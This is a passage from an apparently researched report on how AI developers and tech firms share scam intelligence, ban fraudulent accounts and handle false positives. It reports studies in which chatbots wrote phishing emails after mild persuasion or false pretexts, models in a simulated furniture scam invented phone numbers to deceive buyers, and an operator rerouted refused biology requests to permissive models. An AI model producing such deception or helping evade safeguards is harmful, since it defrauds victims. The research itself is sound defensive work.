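The exchanges between OpenAI and Meta depended on investigators who knew whom to contact. Companies have also set up permanent systems for sharing. Meta, the dating company Match Group and several cryptocurrency companies formed a coalition called Tech Against Scams in May 2024, according to The Record. In December 2025, OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a broader non-profit that brings together governments, police, telecommunications companies and technology companies. GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* says that OpenAI will contribute to research, an advisory board and joint work, but does not commit OpenAI to supplying any particular data.

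GASA also helped found the Global Signal Exchange, a shared database that organisations use to exchange indicators, called signals. Google, another founder, announced the project in *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024). In a pilot, Google contributed more than 100,000 web addresses of bad online merchants and received a million signals from others.

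A central exchange saves much duplicated effort. If 32 organisations each shared data directly with all the others, they would need 496 connections, whereas an exchange needs only 32. Vetted partners control who receives their data, according to GASA's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*.

The exchange held 135 million signals by March 2025. Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange* reported more than 320 million in July, from 32 data providers, and IT Brief New Zealand later reported 1.2 billion. These totals measure how much information participants have contributed, but not how much of it was correct, new to the recipients or recent enough to use.

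A case study that the exchange published in May 2026, *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool* (Lagonsin, 2026), offers better evidence. It reports that Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google used to find a cluster of related Gmail accounts. According to the case study, this data helped disrupt almost 50,000 accounts used for fraud, or about 550 for every address the agency supplied, and over 5,000 fake websites.

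With such a large increase, even a 1 per cent error rate in account linking could cause about 500 innocent people to lose their email accounts. The case also began with information from a law-enforcement agency. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable result from indicators that it found in users' prompts and sent through the exchange.

The international reach of such an exchange matters in cases like Poipet, where the operators worked in Cambodia and sought recruits in India. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a study by Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, examined 37 systems for analysing shared data. Most focused on a single country, although 91 per cent of anti-fraud leaders considered international sharing essential.

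### What the Industry Accord requires

Eleven companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at a United Nations summit in Vienna on 16 March 2026. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. According to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026), Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of counter-fraud, said companies had previously shared information during particular investigations, and that the accord would allow regular exchanges.

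The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) commits its signatories to share best practices and other information about scams "as permitted by applicable law". It lists GASA, Tech Against Scams and the Global Signal Exchange as channels for this sharing. The signatories also agree to provide or adopt a process for police and trusted government partners to report suspected scams. Other commitments include enforcing rules against scams promptly, promoting proportionate identity checks, giving users clear ways to report scams, and educating the public.

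The accord is voluntary, and its signatories agree to carry out their commitments in line with their own policies. It sets no deadlines, penalties or minimum amount of sharing, and it does not require companies to publish results. A company could comply by sharing only general observations about scam trends, without ever passing on a phone number. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Sends Letter to Congress to Stop Growing Threat of Tech-Enabled Scams*, a coalition of consumer groups urges Congress to go further and hold technology companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud.

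Several major AI developers signed the accord, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer. Their absence matters because scam groups increasingly appear to use more than one company's models. Anthropic does share information in other ways. It alerted Apple, Google and other AI developers to the fake dating apps it found in 2026. It also joined GIFCT, an industry forum against terrorism, in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

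Anthropic also uses the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information with OpenAI and Google about unauthorised distillation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. This could incidentally help against scams, since the reseller networks that supply accounts for distillation may also serve scam operations, as the dating-app case suggests. The exchange shows that competing AI developers can share evidence of account abuse.

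The accord also leaves out many of the services that scammers use after they have written their messages. The Wrong Number operation provides an example:

| Stage | Service | Did its provider sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and translation | ChatGPT | Yes (OpenAI) |
| First contact | Text message | No mobile network signed |
| First reply | WhatsApp | Yes (Meta) |
| Instructions from a "mentor" | Telegram | No |
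| Supposed work | TikTok | No |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency | No cryptocurrency exchange signed |

No bank signed the accord either, although the signatories argue that payment services should impose stricter checks than communication services. An AI developer that finds a victim's payment instructions may therefore need another channel to warn the company that could stop the payment.

Some of the missing companies took part in a later international operation. Starks (2026) reported in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase worked with law-enforcement agencies in October 2026. The operation led to 28 arrests and the rescue of 117 trafficking victims. Meta removed more than 3.7 million accounts, groups and pages, and participants shared more than 30 leads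 on scam centres.

It is not clear how much OpenAI contributed to these results or whether the accord made any difference. Such operations had begun before the accord. In March 2026, Meta (2026) described one in Southeast Asia as its second joint enforcement operation since December. Meta used information from law-enforcement agencies to disable more than 150,000 accounts, and Thai police arrested 21 people.

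### False reports and copied errors

Wider sharing also lets mistakes and false accusations spread further. In the October 2025 case, the scammers' claim that a competitor had falsely reported them was an excuse, but a dishonest business could do this to a rival. The Global Signal Exchange tries to prevent false reports by admitting only verified partners. It also has a feedback system intended to improve quality, according to New Business' *Delivering a stepchange fight against online scams*. Verification makes deliberate abuse less likely but doesn't stop honest partners from making mistakes.

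Errors become harder to correct when companies treat each other's decisions as evidence. Suppose a social media company wrongly reports a small travel agency's website. An email provider blocks the site because of that report, then submits its own. A payment company receives both reports and assumes they came from independent investigations.

Suppose the payment company starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the website is fraudulent, and that one report multiplies the odds by 50. The email provider added no new evidence, so the odds should rise only to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 per cent. If the payment company treated the two reports as independent, it would put the odds at 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

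Companies can avoid this mistake by recording where each report originated. APWG's *Legal Frameworks, Data Conventions and Access Controls Animate eCX Trust Architecture* describes an older cybercrime data exchange that tracks the source of its reports. With the source recorded, the payment company could see that both reports relied on the same investigation. It would still need to learn of any correction, and old reports would need to expire. The safest course is for each recipient to look for its own evidence, as WhatsApp did in the phone-number example, although this takes longer than blocking everything on a shared list.

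Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, has stricter rules than the scam accord. According to BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights, companies must sign an agreement before they receive any data. The Tech Coalition, the industry body that runs Lantern, oversees compliance and reviews the accuracy of signals.

Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* says that participants shared nearly a million signals that year, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. That is roughly one action for every 13 signals. The other signals were not necessarily wrong, since a suspect on one service may have no account on another. Outsiders can get some idea of how useful the sharing is from these figures, but not from the Global Signal Exchange's total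 of 1.2 billion signals.

### Privacy and competition law

A scam website's address may reveal nothing about an innocent person, but a phone number usually identifies someone. The risk of exposing an innocent person is greater when the number comes from a conversation with an AI model, because scammers paste in their victims' details too. Telling a bank that one of its customers is being deceived could save that customer's money, but it would also disclose, for example, that the customer had formed a relationship with a fictitious person.

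Companies can reduce the risk by sharing only what the recipient needs. They can also convert phone numbers into scrambled codes and compare those, so that each company learns only which numbers they have in common. But this gives weak protection against a recipient who wants to recover the originals, because a computer could scramble every possible number and compare the results with the shared codes. British mobile numbers, for example, consist of 07 followed by nine digits, so there are at most a billion to try.

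The accord's signatories say that uncertainty about privacy, data-protection and competition law discourages companies from acting against scams. They ask governments to make these laws consistent and to protect companies that act in good faith from liability. This protection would probably encourage companies to share leads, but it could leave the travel agency in the earlier example with no one to sue for its losses. Governments could limit the protection to companies that check the reports they receive and promptly correct their mistakes.

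APWG's experience suggests that legal problems need not prevent sharing. APWG says that in nearly two decades, neither it nor any user of its exchange has faced a formal legal dispute over the data. This is good evidence that companies can agree on workable rules among themselves, but weaker evidence that the system treats outsiders fairly, because people whose websites are blocked may never learn which report was responsible. The exchange also deals mainly in technical records of common cybercrimes, which are usually less personal than details from someone's conversations.

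Competition law raises a different problem, because companies that agree to exclude a customer may be excluding a rival. A reseller of AI models, for instance, might lose access to several developers' models at once because of a competitor's accusation. The risk is smaller if companies share evidence but each decides separately how to act on it. The accord lets each signatory make that decision under its own policies, which makes the accord harder to enforce but less likely to become an agreement on whom to ban.

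## How much account bans reduce scams

When several companies act on the same lead, a scam operation can lose its AI accounts, messaging groups and advertisements within days. This protects people only if the operation then reaches fewer victims or takes less money from them. Developers publish much more about the accounts they ban than about what the operators do next, so most of the evidence on the effect of bans is indirect. It comes from cases of operators who returned, tests of what other models will do, and crime statistics.

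### What would show that bans work

The best evidence that account bans reduce scams would be a fall in the number of victims. An AI developer cannot count victims, but a messaging service could come closer. Suppose OpenAI bans a cluster of accounts and gives WhatsApp the phone numbers that the operators used. WhatsApp could compare how many strangers replied to those numbers in the two weeks before and after the ban, and make the same comparison for similar operations whose AI accounts were not banned. In practice, WhatsApp would ban the numbers as soon as it had enough evidence, which is better for the targets but makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two bans.

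A ban might also make a scam less profitable. Suppose replacing an account costs an operation $50 in fees and staff time. If the old account helped obtain 100 payments before it was banned, the ban adds 50 cents to the cost of each payment. If it helped obtain only two, the ban adds $25 to each, which could ruin a scam that depends on small sums.

The time an operation spends without access matters too. If it uses a model for *T* days before each ban and needs *D* days to return, then

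share of time lost = *D* / (*T* + *D*)

A scam operation that runs for 60 days before a ban and returns 3 days later loses about 5 per cent of its time. Banning it ten times sooner, after 6 days, or keeping it away ten times longer, for 30 days, would raise the loss to 33 per cent. If the operators can do 90 per cent of their usual work with another model in the meantime, a 33 per cent loss falls to about 3 per cent.

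Developers could publish both figures for the operations they catch, but they know only about the returns they detect. If a developer bans 100 operations and detects 20 of them returning, the other 80 may have given up, moved to another company's model or come back unnoticed. A developer that became worse at recognising returning operators would therefore report a lower return rate.

### What developers publish about scams

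OpenAI and Anthropic describe how particular scam operations worked, but they rarely say how long the operators had been using the model or whether they came back. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 publication are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse." Counts of banned accounts do not provide this information, because one operator can hold many accounts. For example, one person in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

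Google's public reporting has concentrated more on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) highlighted malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 edition covered reconnaissance, deceptive messages, malware and distillation. Some of this work is relevant to fraud. TechRadar's *AI malware, Gemini lures and more* reported that Google had seen growing use of AI to create phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for stealing login details. These kits differ greatly from an operation like Date Bait, where staff worked on each victim in conversation.

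Microsoft's joint disclosure with OpenAI in February 2024 was also about state-linked hackers. Meta has published large totals for its action against scam centres, but these count accounts on WhatsApp and its other services, where scammers contact people, rather than misuse of its AI models. Neither xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to questions for Reuters' September 2025 investigation, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

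Developers of open-weight models could report on misuse of the chatbots and APIs they run themselves. But they receive no data from copies that other people have downloaded, so their reports could cover only part of the misuse.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified their behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into.

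Anthropic classified all 832 accounts in the same way, so it could compare one period with another. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. This could mean that attackers had become more dangerous, that Anthropic had become better at finding the dangerous ones, or both. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to assess, so it may not represent other banned accounts.

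The study does not measure whether bans worked, and doing so would be hard. AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6 per cent over the period, but Anthropic's records would look the same whether phishers had been deterred or had switched to another developer's model.

A similar study of scams could list each banned operation's type of scam, languages, number of accounts, days of activity before the ban and any known return to the platform. It could also record whether the operators used the model to contact targets, play on their emotions or extract money. None of this would require publishing a prompt or identifying a victim. With even 100 operations, readers could begin to see whether developers were finding scammers faster from one year to the next.

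### How quickly operators return

OpenAI reports that scam centres very often try to restart after being disrupted, changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection. It does not say how many succeed or how long they take.

The clearest published evidence of how quickly a banned operator can return comes from a biology case in Anthropic's September 2026 publication. In May 2026, the company investigated a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Some of the researchers were working on ways to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through ordinary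 consumer subscriptions under new identities. By then, the operator had also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

In Anthropic's largest distillation case, Alibaba was using two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A scam operation that buys access from a reseller could recover in much the same way, because the reseller is responsible for replacing banned accounts.

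Most scammers may find it harder to return after a ban than these cases suggest. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and the biology platform's operator was a software developer with customers to keep. A team of scam workers with ordinary ChatGPT accounts may have more difficulty returning, although their supervisors have money and a strong reason to try.

A returning operator may also be easier to catch the second time. After banning the Bangladeshi fake-news accounts, Anthropic said it expected the operator to open new ones and had built detection based on the operation's habits. If that detection shortens the time to the next ban from 60 days to 6, it cuts a scam's working time as much as keeping the scammers away ten times longer would.

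### Whether other models would do the same work

Some operators do not need to return because they already use several developers' models, as the dating-app studio did. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Google researchers had found a hacker using a tool that could send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. An operator who uses several models could lose one account and keep working the same day. How much a ban disrupts such an operator depends on which tasks the remaining models will perform, which researchers have tested in several ways.

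In a 2025 investigation, Reuters asked six chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused openly criminal requests, but they complied after mild persuasion or a simple false explanation. Their answers also varied by chance. Grok refused to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter repeated the request in a new session.

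Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested six models with 40 prompts each, covering four kinds of request. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied at least 70 per cent of the time with at least one kind of request.

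The reporters then chose nine emails that seemed likely to work, and the researchers tested them on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The researchers sent 268 emails in total, so the click rate per email was 4.5 per cent. That is slightly below the 5.8 per cent rate from the security company Proofpoint, whose customers send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. Reuters compared Proofpoint's rate, which is a share of emails, with the share of volunteers who clicked.

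The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful, but selecting the best emails would have raised the success rate. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the test shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that work, but not that these work better than emails scammers write themselves.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 14 models sequences of 12 prompts about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost alone). Of more than 20,000 responses, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained generic information at most. Only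 5.6 per cent scored 4 or higher, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Two of the 14 were open-weight models that others had modified to remove their safeguards, and 22.5 per cent of their responses scored 4 or higher. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, is small enough to run on a good home computer. Some safety training remained after the modification. When asked for realistic backstories for fake dating profiles, one of the two models supplied usable material but also advised the scammer to be "authentic and honest".

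Mai and colleagues used fixed prompts and only basic attempts to get past safeguards, so a persistent criminal might have obtained more. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The newest test is *I Do Intend to Deliver* by Megan Squire (2026), a researcher at the security company F-Secure. Squire had ten current models play a seller offering free patio furniture for an upfront $70 delivery fee. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. Each model also played the buyer, with four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded, in 120 conversations.

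| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
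| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61 per cent. Grok refused every time, a year after an earlier version had written phishing emails for Reuters. Claude Opus rarely refused, but it usually protected the buyer just as well by agreeing to take the money only when the furniture arrived, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

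Squire's instructions never mentioned a scam, or that the seller had no furniture or would fail to deliver it. A genuine seller who offered delivery could have given a model much the same instructions, although the order to discourage buyers from collecting the furniture was suspicious. Some of the 737 payments may therefore reflect how ordinary the scam looks more than how readily the models cheat. The clearest deception came when guarded buyers asked who they were dealing with. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

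Real people might pay more or less often than the simulated buyers did. Each model also played both sides, so Claude Opus may have looked safer partly because it was a more suspicious buyer. The results still suggest that an operation banned by Anthropic could switch to another model for this kind of conversation at little cost. With DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron or Qwen, running both sides of the conversations cost less than half a cent for each payment obtained. Even a hundredfold increase would keep that below 50 cents, compared with a fee of at least $35.

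All these tests measure how models respond to requests to plan a fraud, write a deceptive message or play the scammer. Scam operations mostly ask for translation, and a model with a perfect score on every test might still provide it.

### Moving to downloaded models

If a scam group moves from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic can still look for it. If the group rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company may be able to detect the misuse, though the model's developer cannot. If the group runs the model on its own computers, no one else sees the prompts and there is no account to ban.

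People who have worked inside scam centres mainly describe using commercial AI services. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* notes that scammers could use open-source models with their safeguards removed, but that commercial providers host the most powerful models and crime syndicates already use them. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who was forced to work in a compound on the Myanmar–Thailand border until April 2025, told Reuters that ChatGPT was the AI tool scammers used most. Two other former captives described using it routinely. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so it cannot show whether later bans have led scam centres to use more open-source models.

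A case from another field shows that moving to local models is practical. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to write software for a mass-surveillance platform in Mali. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but did not affect the platform.

Moving to a weaker model can still reduce harm if the work is difficult. In another biology case, Anthropic's safeguards limited a bird-flu researcher to its least capable models, and the company judged that these had helped much less than its best models would have. The move reduces harm less in fraud, because tasks such as translating a flirtatious message don't require one of the best models.

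*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes wasting the scammers' computing budget, a defence that does not depend on controlling the model. A defender who suspects they are talking to an automated system sends it short, harmless requests that require very long answers, such as a mathematical problem that the system keeps trying and failing to finish. Over 50 rounds, this made three types of AI system process 568 to 2,487 times as much text as they otherwise would have.

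If the same multiples applied to a conversation that normally cost half a cent, the scammer would pay roughly $3 to $12, but one $35 payment from a victim would cover several of these conversations. Scammers could also limit how long their systems keep talking, and the method would do little against operations in which people write to the victims.

### Why loss figures cannot settle the question

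Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported that fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses and that people over 60 lost about $7.7 billion, 37 per cent more than in 2024.

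Losses rose by about a quarter during a year in which OpenAI and Anthropic banned many scam accounts. This does not show that the bans failed, because losses might have risen even faster without them. Reported losses also depend on how many payments banks stop, whether police raid scam compounds, cryptocurrency prices, and how willing victims are to report what happened, so even a fall would not have shown that the bans worked.

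The operations that developers catch are also too small to show up in national totals. If Date Bait really made $5,000 a day, it took about $1.8 million a year, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the American total. Its victims were Indonesian, so stopping it would not have changed the American figures.

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It received more than 22,000, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the bureau thinks the true figures could be higher. A victim might notice a fake video but would rarely know that a scammer had used ChatGPT to translate the messages, so the count probably misses most of the AI use that developers describe in their scam cases.

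Figures for particular types of scam are closer to the developers' cases but have their own problems. IC3 put 2025 losses at $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $929 million for romance scams. An operation that begins with romance and ends with a false investment could belong in either category, so a shift between the two might reflect only a change in how victims describe the crime. ASIS International reported that IC3 also received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That averages over $130,000 per complaint, which is surprisingly high for people who have already lost their savings, so the estimate may include some money lost in the original scam.

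### Banning an operation or watching it

The strongest reason to ban scam accounts may be the information the developer gains by investigating them. A new AI account costs scammers little, but the investigation can reveal phone numbers, websites and payment details that cost more to replace. When other companies act on those details, the operation can lose its means of contacting people as well as the AI it used for translation. The ban also interrupts conversations already under way, which may give some victims time to reconsider.

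After a developer bans scammers' accounts, it can no longer see what they are doing. OpenAI could see one group drafting excuses for WhatsApp's bans because the group was still using ChatGPT. A ban that drives scammers to downloaded models could leave them almost as productive as before and much harder to find.

A developer could delay the ban and keep watching, but scammers would then keep using its model to defraud people the developer could have protected. The case for waiting is strongest when investigators expect to identify the rest of a network within days and can pass on leads about current victims in the meantime. It is weak once the investigation stops producing new leads.

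Heiding and Lermen argue that developers' voluntary efforts are too inconsistent. They suggest governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor for and disrupt misuse, and holding them liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. If such a law applied to every major commercial provider, a banned operation would have fewer providers to switch to. The law could also encourage developers to ban more people on weaker evidence, and it would not reach a scam centre that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

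## Anthropic's ban and appeal figures: the problem of false positives

Banning accounts on weaker evidence catches more scammers but also shuts out more innocent users. No major AI developer appears to publish how often it bans people by mistake. Anthropic comes closest, because every six months it publishes the number of accounts banned, appeals received and bans reversed.

### Four half-years of bans and appeals

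According to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the next six months, nearly eight times as many. The table's figures for the two earlier half-years come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

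| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

These totals cover breaches of Anthropic's usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so a student who opened an account from an unsupported country counts the same as a worker in a scam centre. The company does not break the totals down by reason, so the number of accounts banned for scams cannot be worked out from them.

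Anthropic does not explain the jump in 2026. Claude had more users, and reseller networks may explain many of the bans because they replace the accounts they lose. A change of definition is a less likely cause, since both 2026 editions describe the same grounds for bans. Those grounds are wider than in the two 2025 documents, which mention only breaches of the usage policy, so the older counts may be narrower.

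The next total may be higher still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, based on the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic therefore loses money when it bans paying customers, which discourages both careless and justified bans.

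### What a reversal rate can reveal

The figures angered many Claude users in China. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, took the failure of about nine in ten appeals as a sign that the appeal process was almost useless. That might be true, but most appeals would also fail if most bans were correct.

The reversal rate also doesn't show that a tenth of all bans were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Anthropic received only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. A reseller who loses one account out of thousands has little reason to appeal. An innocent person who used Claude twice a month may not bother either, while a scammer might appeal because they have nothing to lose by trying.

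If every reversal corrects a mistake, the number of wrongful bans is

wrongful bans = reversals / (*a* × *c*)

where *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and *c* is the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose half of them appeal and 80 per cent of those succeed. The 42,000 reversals would then imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9 per cent of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those succeed, the answer is 840,000, or 7.4 per cent. Anthropic's figures fit both.

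Some reversals may not correct a mistake, because a reviewer might believe a scammer's false explanation or give a guilty user a second chance.

Between the last two periods, the share of banned users who appealed barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. Either way, unless most of the reversals were errors, the company wrongly banned tens of thousands of accounts in six months.

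A developer could get a much better estimate by drawing 1,000 banned accounts at random and asking new reviewers to judge them without seeing the original decision. If the reviewers found 20 of the bans wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2 per cent, with a margin of roughly one percentage point. Sampling each type of violation separately would show whether bans for fraud were wrong more or less often than other bans.

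### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no worldwide count of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes enforcement data for the European Union, but it counts warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The totals could therefore be much higher than the number of people who lost an account.

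The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires companies to report the possible error rate of their automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI responded by describing how it trains and supervises its human reviewers, but gave no rate of mistaken account terminations.

Google does not appear to publish ban and appeal counts for its Gemini models. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of data from the largest online services, found that Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints under the DSA in the second half of 2025 but did not disclose their outcomes. The services that did disclose outcomes reversed 39.1 per cent of the complaints they decided. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 10.6 per cent, because the DSA data includes disputes about individual posts and comes mostly from TikTok, Meta and Google.

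### How rarity multiplies mistakes

On a large platform, scammers may be much rarer than in the earlier invented example, where they ran one account in 500. Suppose, for illustration, that scammers run 1,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts, or one in 10,000. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag 900 scammers and about 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

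Suppose the developer then applies a second check to the flagged accounts, as accurate as the detector and with independent errors. It would keep 810 of the 900 scammers but only 1 per cent of the flagged innocent users.

| Independent checks an account must fail | Scammers | Innocent users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| Three | 729 | about 10 | 99% |

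Each extra check also lets some scammers go. After three, the developer has missed 271 of the 1,000.

Real checks are seldom independent, because behaviour that causes one to flag an innocent user often causes the next to do the same. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 innocent users do work that resembles fraud, such as collecting examples of scam messages. A second classifier that reads the same conversations might flag half of them again, along with 1 per cent of the other 80,000. That would leave 10,800 innocent users flagged instead of 1,000, and precision would be about 7 per cent instead of 45. The second classifier is also more likely to catch scammers whom the first caught easily, but even if it caught all 900, precision would stay below 8 per cent.

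A check is more independent when it uses a different kind of evidence. For example, recipients' reports to a messaging company do not depend on how an AI developer's classifier labels a prompt. A human reviewer adds less if the developer shows them only the sentences that triggered the flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss context.

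### Lawful uses that look like scams

People who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam are probably the largest group at risk of false positives. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT for such checks millions of times a month, and estimated that this was up to three times as common as using it for scams. For every scam operation it described that month, it found people who had used ChatGPT to identify that scam.

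That estimate counts uses rather than accounts, so innocent accounts may outnumber scam accounts by much more than three to one. If a scam account makes 300 requests a month and each worried recipient makes one, three checks for every scam request would mean 900 innocent accounts for each scam account. Requiring several flags on an account before reviewing it would protect most of these people, but not a fraud-helpline volunteer who checks dozens of messages every week.

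Fraud researchers are harder to recognise because their work may involve asking a model to write scams, as it did for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. A novelist's account may be easier to clear if the dialogue appears among pages of narration and the novelist never pastes in replies from real people.

People whose work deals with misuse can also be mistaken for participants in it. In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reported losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve testing companies' defences by attacking them. The recruiter suspected that the résumés had triggered the ban, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

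Sales teams share some of the habits that exposed Date Bait. They may write under a single friendly persona, offer discounts that expire at midnight, and keep a daily list of prospects with how much each is likely to spend. Honest companion apps can also look like scams because they send affectionate messages, and banning one by mistake would cut off all its customers as well as the business.

Location can help a developer decide where to look first, but it is a poor reason for a ban. Suppose half of the 1,000 scammers in the illustration were among 100,000 accounts in one region known for scam centres. An account there would be 50 times as likely as the platform's average to belong to a scammer, yet 99.5 per cent of the region's users would be innocent. The detector would flag 450 scammers and 995 innocent people there, a precision of 31 per cent. Mobile networks and VPNs that share addresses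 among many customers make location an even weaker clue.

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic was judging them by nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported that several had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport for an identity check. One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic's policy restricts countries and regions and does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic says it uses verification for security and compliance. Anthropic had not addressed these complaints, so the passports may not have been the cause. The reports do not connect these users to scams, but the complaints show how a check meant to clear innocent people can also lead to disputed bans.

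### Warnings and human review

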